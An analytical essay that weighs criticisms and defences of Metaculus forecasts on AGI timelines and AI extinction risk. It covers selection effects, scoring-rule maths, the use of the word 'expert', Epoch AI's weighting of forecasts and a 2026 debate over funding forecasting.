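Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours and a member of the effective-altruist community, wrote in his 2025 review of AGI forecasts that Metaculus seemed to suffer from selection effects, with forecasts coming from people who are "unusually into AI". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most detailed version of this criticism from outside that community. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that forecasters overlap strongly with effective altruists and with people worried about extinction. They say people who fear AI have more reason to take up forecasting, which skews the group toward that view, but they don't accuse individual forecasters of bias.

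The argument has three premises:

1. The people who answer Metaculus's AI questions are unusually interested in AI, and many belong to communities that worry about it. Recruitment through Astral Codex Ten and the EA Forum makes this likely, but nobody has counted these people on the AGI questions.
2. They formed their views from the same few sources. This is probably true to some extent, but nobody has measured how strongly their errors about AGI are correlated.
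3. Events don't correct those views before AGI arrives. This holds for the chance of extinction, but forecasters can compare their dates with benchmark scores and other milestones along the way.

If all three hold, the published number is mostly a summary of what one circle already believed.

A second Princeton group lends this some support. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues treat AI forecasting as one of four ways the AI safety community develops and spreads its ideas, along with online community-building, research papers and prize competitions. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

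The Metaculus date for AGI has moved much more. According to Todd, it was 50 years away in 2020, or around 2070. By October 2022 Epoch AI recorded a median of 2039. Over the same period Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a well-known report on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, moved her median from 2050 to 2040. Her dates come from AISafety.info's *When do experts think human level AI will be created*, a list of forecasts for newcomers to the subject. So the crowd started about 20 years later than one of the community's best-known forecasters and ended within a year of her. The same AI progress may have persuaded both. But if the crowd had only been repeating the community's beliefs, it should have started closer to her date, although she was forecasting a somewhat different event.

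Narayanan and Kapoor think the arrival of AI milestones is worth forecasting, and they don't extend their complaint about bias to those forecasts. They agree with the crowd's 96% forecast for human-machine parity before 2040, but they dispute its importance because they think the question's definition of parity is too watered down to mean much for policy. The question defines parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

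Their complaint about bias concerns extinction, where Metaculus's forecasts are low by the community's standards. Dickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk Forecast?*, generally believes Metaculus's forecasts, but not on this subject. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 50%, while the forecast on the most active Metaculus question was a 0.3% chance of human extinction from any cause by then. His figure also covers disasters that people survive, but a gap of more than a hundredfold suggests that Metaculus forecasters don't simply share his outlook.

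Dickens got much higher figures from other Metaculus questions. A series on global catastrophes implied a 12% chance that the population would fall by more than 95% before 2100. Twelve days later, a reader redid the calculation and got 3.5%, by multiplying a 35% chance of a catastrophe by a 10% chance that it would be that bad. The extinction question was then at 0.5%. The 3.5% and 0.5% figures are compatible if one in seven such collapses kills everyone, but the fall from 12% to 3.5% shows how much the apparent risk depends on which figure someone quotes.

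Quotation adds another selection effect. The EA Forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of...* points out that people are more likely to repeat a guess that AGI will arrive shockingly soon than one that it will arrive after 2100. Even if Metaculus forecasters were perfectly representative of humanity, newspapers and forums could still mostly report their earliest dates.

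### Why a good record can't settle the risk figures

Narayanan and Kapoor would not be reassured by a figure as low as 0.3%, since the true chance could be far lower. They use a thought experiment to show why a forecaster's record wouldn't reveal such an overestimate. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always enters the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If they answer different sets of questions, it takes on the order of a hundred million questions before the first can be expected to have the better logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion for the Brier score.

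The numbers are so large because the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and by less than a percentage point on that one. If *ε* is the 1% floor, the average difference in log score is proportional to *ε*², while the variance due to luck is about 0.1 per question. The number of questions needed therefore grows with 1/*ε*⁴, and 1/*ε*⁴ is 100 million when *ε* is 0.01.

The comparison is easier on Metaculus, where people can answer the same questions and so share most of the luck. The average advantage is *ε*²/4 per question, and the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of about *ε*/2. For the first forecaster to be ahead with 95% probability, the number of questions has to be about

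(1.645 × (*ε*/2) / (*ε*²/4))² = (3.29 / *ε*)² ≈ 108,000

This is about a thousandth of the original figure, but still far more questions than anyone is likely to answer. A crowd could have an excellent record and still assign a 1% probability to catastrophes that are thousands of times less likely than that.

Forecasters' incentives could push the risk figures too high or too low. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the log score penalizes underestimates so heavily that an unsure forecaster should answer towards the high end. Dickens quotes a forecaster who has heard people joke about forecasting low, since nobody gets a score if everyone is dead. The same forecaster thinks one of their own comments arguably changed the crowd's estimates by about 10%, which would mean that many people relied on one source.

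### The word "expert"

The AISafety.info article opens by telling readers that "experts think human-level AI is likely to arrive in your lifetime". Its list of forecasts then puts the Metaculus dates, at the time 2031 for general AI and 2027 for weakly general AI, directly after a survey of AI researchers. When the team posted the article on the EA Forum, a reader objected along these lines:

1. The article offers its list as evidence of what experts think. The title and the opening sentence both say so.
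2. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus. This is true.
3. A forecast that anyone can join isn't an expert forecast. This is right as a matter of ordinary English, though an unknown number of the forecasters may be AI researchers.

Metaculus therefore shouldn't appear on the list without an explanation. The team agreed that it would be wrong to call these expert predictions and promised to make the article clearer. They suggested a footnote saying that most of the forecasters aren't experts in the field, but that Metaculus's record compares favourably with those of many AI experts and superforecasters. The reader wanted the explanation in the main text, because anyone who hadn't heard of Metaculus would otherwise assume it was a panel of experts.

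A development copy of *When do experts think human-level AI will be created?*, with figures from July 2025, still lists Metaculus without the clarification, though the official version may differ. The copy does add the researchers' 2116 date for the full automation of labour next to their 2047 date, as another reader had asked.

Our World in Data's *AI timelines* raises a similar problem. Its chart covers 812 AI experts, 315 Metaculus forecasters and Cotra. The chart labels the groups separately, but the article describes the disagreement as one "between experts". Metaculus forecasters make up 28% of the 1,128 people covered, although the chart shows only their combined forecast.

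The proposed footnote is a defence of the forecasters' accuracy, not their credentials. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust all the extinction figures but would still prefer trained forecasters to AI experts, because they think specialists tend to forecast worse. The objection to calling the forecasts expert opinion is right however accurate they turn out to be. Many people trust bookmakers' odds, which aren't expert opinion either.

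### Too little thought

Eli Lifland, the forecaster and *AI 2027* co-author, explained in 2022 why he gave little weight to Metaculus on AI. His argument rests on four premises, the last of which he left unstated:

1. The scoring system rewarded very shallow forecasts on a large number of questions. This was true of the old points system, though less so of the newer scores.
2. Most people who forecast on AI had therefore studied it very little. Lifland guessed that fewer than 20% had done work equivalent to reading a long report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, but nobody has collected data on this.
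3. Metaculus combines forecasts from anyone with an account, not from a select group of high performers. This is true, but on popular yes-or-no questions the rest of the crowd beat the top performers.
4. People who study AI more closely forecast it better. This sounds obvious, but participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had months to study the questions and still badly underestimated AI progress.

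Lifland knew the incentives well. A reader pointed out that he ranked tenth on the leaderboard that rewarded volume and was about as accurate as the whole crowd. The reader thought Lifland would have clearly beaten the crowd if he had answered fewer questions. If so, the points system had made a strong forecaster less accurate.

Lifland later added that the Metaculus Prediction was hardly better than the Community Prediction. This counts somewhat against his own argument, because giving more weight to proven forecasters improved the predictions very little. He could reply that a good record of forecasting elections doesn't make up for not having studied AI.

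Lifland's criticism is hard to reconcile with the suspicion that Metaculus forecasters repeat a community's worldview. Carlsmith's report, written for Open Philanthropy, is one of that community's best-known arguments for taking the risk of an AI takeover seriously. Lifland would trust a forecaster more for having worked through it, while somebody worried about an echo chamber might trust that forecaster less. And if more than 80% of the forecasters have never done that much reading, most of them can't be repeating the community's detailed arguments.

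They could still be repeating its conclusions. A person who spends two minutes on the AGI question may take a date from a podcast, a headline or the Community Prediction itself. Both criticisms would then be right, and the number would deserve less weight than either critic alone would give it.

### Useful informed opinion

A product manager at Metaculus answered Narayanan and Kapoor in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. Together with points that other defenders make, the case runs as follows:

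1. Metaculus has a good general record. It does, but its record on AI was much weaker when analysts checked it in 2023, especially for forecasts made a year ahead.
2. Its forecasts are public and dated, so people can see when the crowd changed its view. This is true, although a few dozen new arrivals can move the number without anybody changing their mind.
3. A crowd that is right about the pace of AI progress probably understands what drives it. This is plausible for the near future, but people who agree about benchmarks can disagree by decades about AGI.
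4. Informed people trust it. Staff at Epoch AI gave it the second-highest weight among five judgment-based forecasts, though they knew the source well and were not neutral judges.

The defenders conclude only that the AI numbers deserve some weight. The product manager's best example of a dated forecast is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Metaculus published a question about it on 11 December 2021. The crowd gave a 34% chance on 15 December, 45% on 28 January 2022 and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Meanwhile, one magazine ran a headline saying Moscow probably wouldn't move, and President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Readers could compare the crowd's numbers from week to week far more easily than those phrases. AGI forecasts are just as easy to compare, but there is no result a few weeks later to show whether the crowd moved in the right direction.

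Another of the product manager's examples unintentionally shows that numbers can also reveal a mistake that nobody could catch if the risk were only called "negligible". It imagines someone who gives AI a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and a 1% chance of causing a certain huge cyberattack, and who would raise the risk of extinction to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction after it is one in 100,000, ten times the person's original estimate.

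### What Epoch's weight means

The weight that defenders quote comes from *Literature review of TAI timelines* (Sevilla, 2023), where TAI stands for transformative AI. Eight Epoch AI staff members judged how likely each of five TAI forecasts was to be well calibrated. Epoch scaled each person's answers to add up to 1, then averaged them across the eight people.

| Forecast | Average weight | Chance of TAI or AGI by 2050 |
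|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 60% |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% |
| Ajeya Cotra | 0.17 | 60% |
| Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy | 0.12 | 44% |
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 0.08 | 40% |

The 0.23 is the share of trust that Epoch's staff gave Metaculus among the five, not a 23% chance that Metaculus was right. Equal trust would have given each 0.20, so Metaculus came out only slightly ahead of that. Individual staff members gave it between 0.14 and 0.40.

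The weight also had little effect on the result. Epoch combined the forecasts by averaging the logarithms of their odds, which gives 57% by 2050. Without Metaculus, the same method gives 55%, because Samotsvety and Cotra had given almost the same probability.

The agreement between Metaculus and Samotsvety, which received the two highest weights, is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups didn't overlap. Epoch describes Samotsvety as a team chosen for strong performance on Metaculus and in other contests. One reader of the literature review wanted it to be clearer how independent the forecasts were, and assumed that the Metaculus figure already incorporated the others. Epoch says that most of its staff knew Metaculus and Samotsvety well and had relatively high trust in them. The survey of 738 AI researchers received the lowest weight. A critic who thinks that one circle produces these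 forecasts could fairly add that people close to that circle also set the weights.

Epoch cautioned that the accuracy of Metaculus's long-range AI forecasts was unclear. The forecast its staff assessed came from 314 people, about a sixth of the number who have now answered the question about general AI.

### The 2026 argument over funding

A broader dispute began in 2026 with *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, a post by a former number one forecaster on the prediction site Manifold. The post estimates that effective altruists have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and it finds almost no decisions that this spending demonstrably improved. It argues that funding continued because forecasting had become part of effective altruist and rationalist culture, like living in group houses.

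That describes how many people in those communities forecast, but the worldview argument depends on how many Metaculus forecasters belong to them. The post is also about usefulness, which depends on more than accuracy. An accurate date for AGI would be useless if nobody acted on it, and an inaccurate one could do harm if thousands of people planned their careers around it.

The head of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that people do plan careers around AI timelines, which is a reason to collect forecasts carefully. Comparing the AI safety community's forecasts with those of more typical experts would help show how far to trust each group. However, the institute's head admitted that surprisingly few experts in its studies expected AI to transform the world in the way that AI company leaders and safety researchers often describe. This made it difficult to test the two outlooks against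 each other properly, so the institute plans to recruit more people who hold this minority view. It could find many of them on Metaculus, if the AGI forecasters there really expect what their dates suggest.

In the EA Forum discussion of the post, a commenter found this defence "mostly empty" without its arguments about AI. The institute's head largely accepted the premise, replying that most of the institute's funding had gone to AI projects and that funders should judge it on those. The value of this kind of forecasting therefore depends heavily on how good the AI forecasts are.

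Commenters had mixed views of Metaculus. One professional forecaster liked it, but thought it had absorbed a lot of money without clearly changing much. Another commenter had posted questions there to learn the answers, but usually didn't update on the results because so few people had forecast. Many smaller AI questions, though not the AGI dates, have that problem. The post's author suggested asking three smart people instead. An economist replied that even five forecasts provide much of the benefit of a crowd, so a quick poll of colleagues could rival a small Metaculus question.

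In the LessWrong discussion of the post, Lifland took a position close to his 2022 one. He was much more excited about deep work such as *AI 2027*, whose main value doesn't lie in a specific number, than about combining many people's brief forecasts. But he thought such forecasts could become quite useful as AGI gets closer, because forecasters will have better trends to extrapolate and important questions will need shorter chains of reasoning. If he is right, the Metaculus date should deserve more weight as it approaches.

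### What would separate the readings

The objection to the word "expert" is compatible with any of the other views. Forecasters who share a worldview can also produce useful forecasts, since a community that spends a lot of time thinking about AI may be right about it. Critics and defenders often agree that the forecasters are unusually interested in AI, but critics see this interest as a source of bias and defenders see it as a source of knowledge.

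Metaculus could find out a good deal by asking everyone with an active forecast on the AGI question about their community ties and how many hours they had spent on it. It could then recalculate the median for different groups:

| Test | If the number reflects a worldview | If it reflects too little thought | If it reflects informed opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out people with ties to the two communities | Date moves much later | Little change | Little change |
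| Keep only people who spent at least ten hours | Little change, or earlier | Large change | Little change |
| Score AI forecasts made several years ahead | Most events come later than forecast | Large errors in both directions | Small errors, better than extending past trends |

The first two tests would show where the date comes from but not whether it is right. If leaving out rationalists and effective altruists moved the median from 2030 to 2045, the remaining forecasters might be less biased, or they might just know less about AI. The second test is also weak because people who spend ten hours on the AGI question probably already cared about AI. Paying randomly chosen forecasters to study the question, with reading from both sceptics and believers, would avoid this.

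Only the last test concerns accuracy, and it should cover slow periods of AI progress as well as fast ones.
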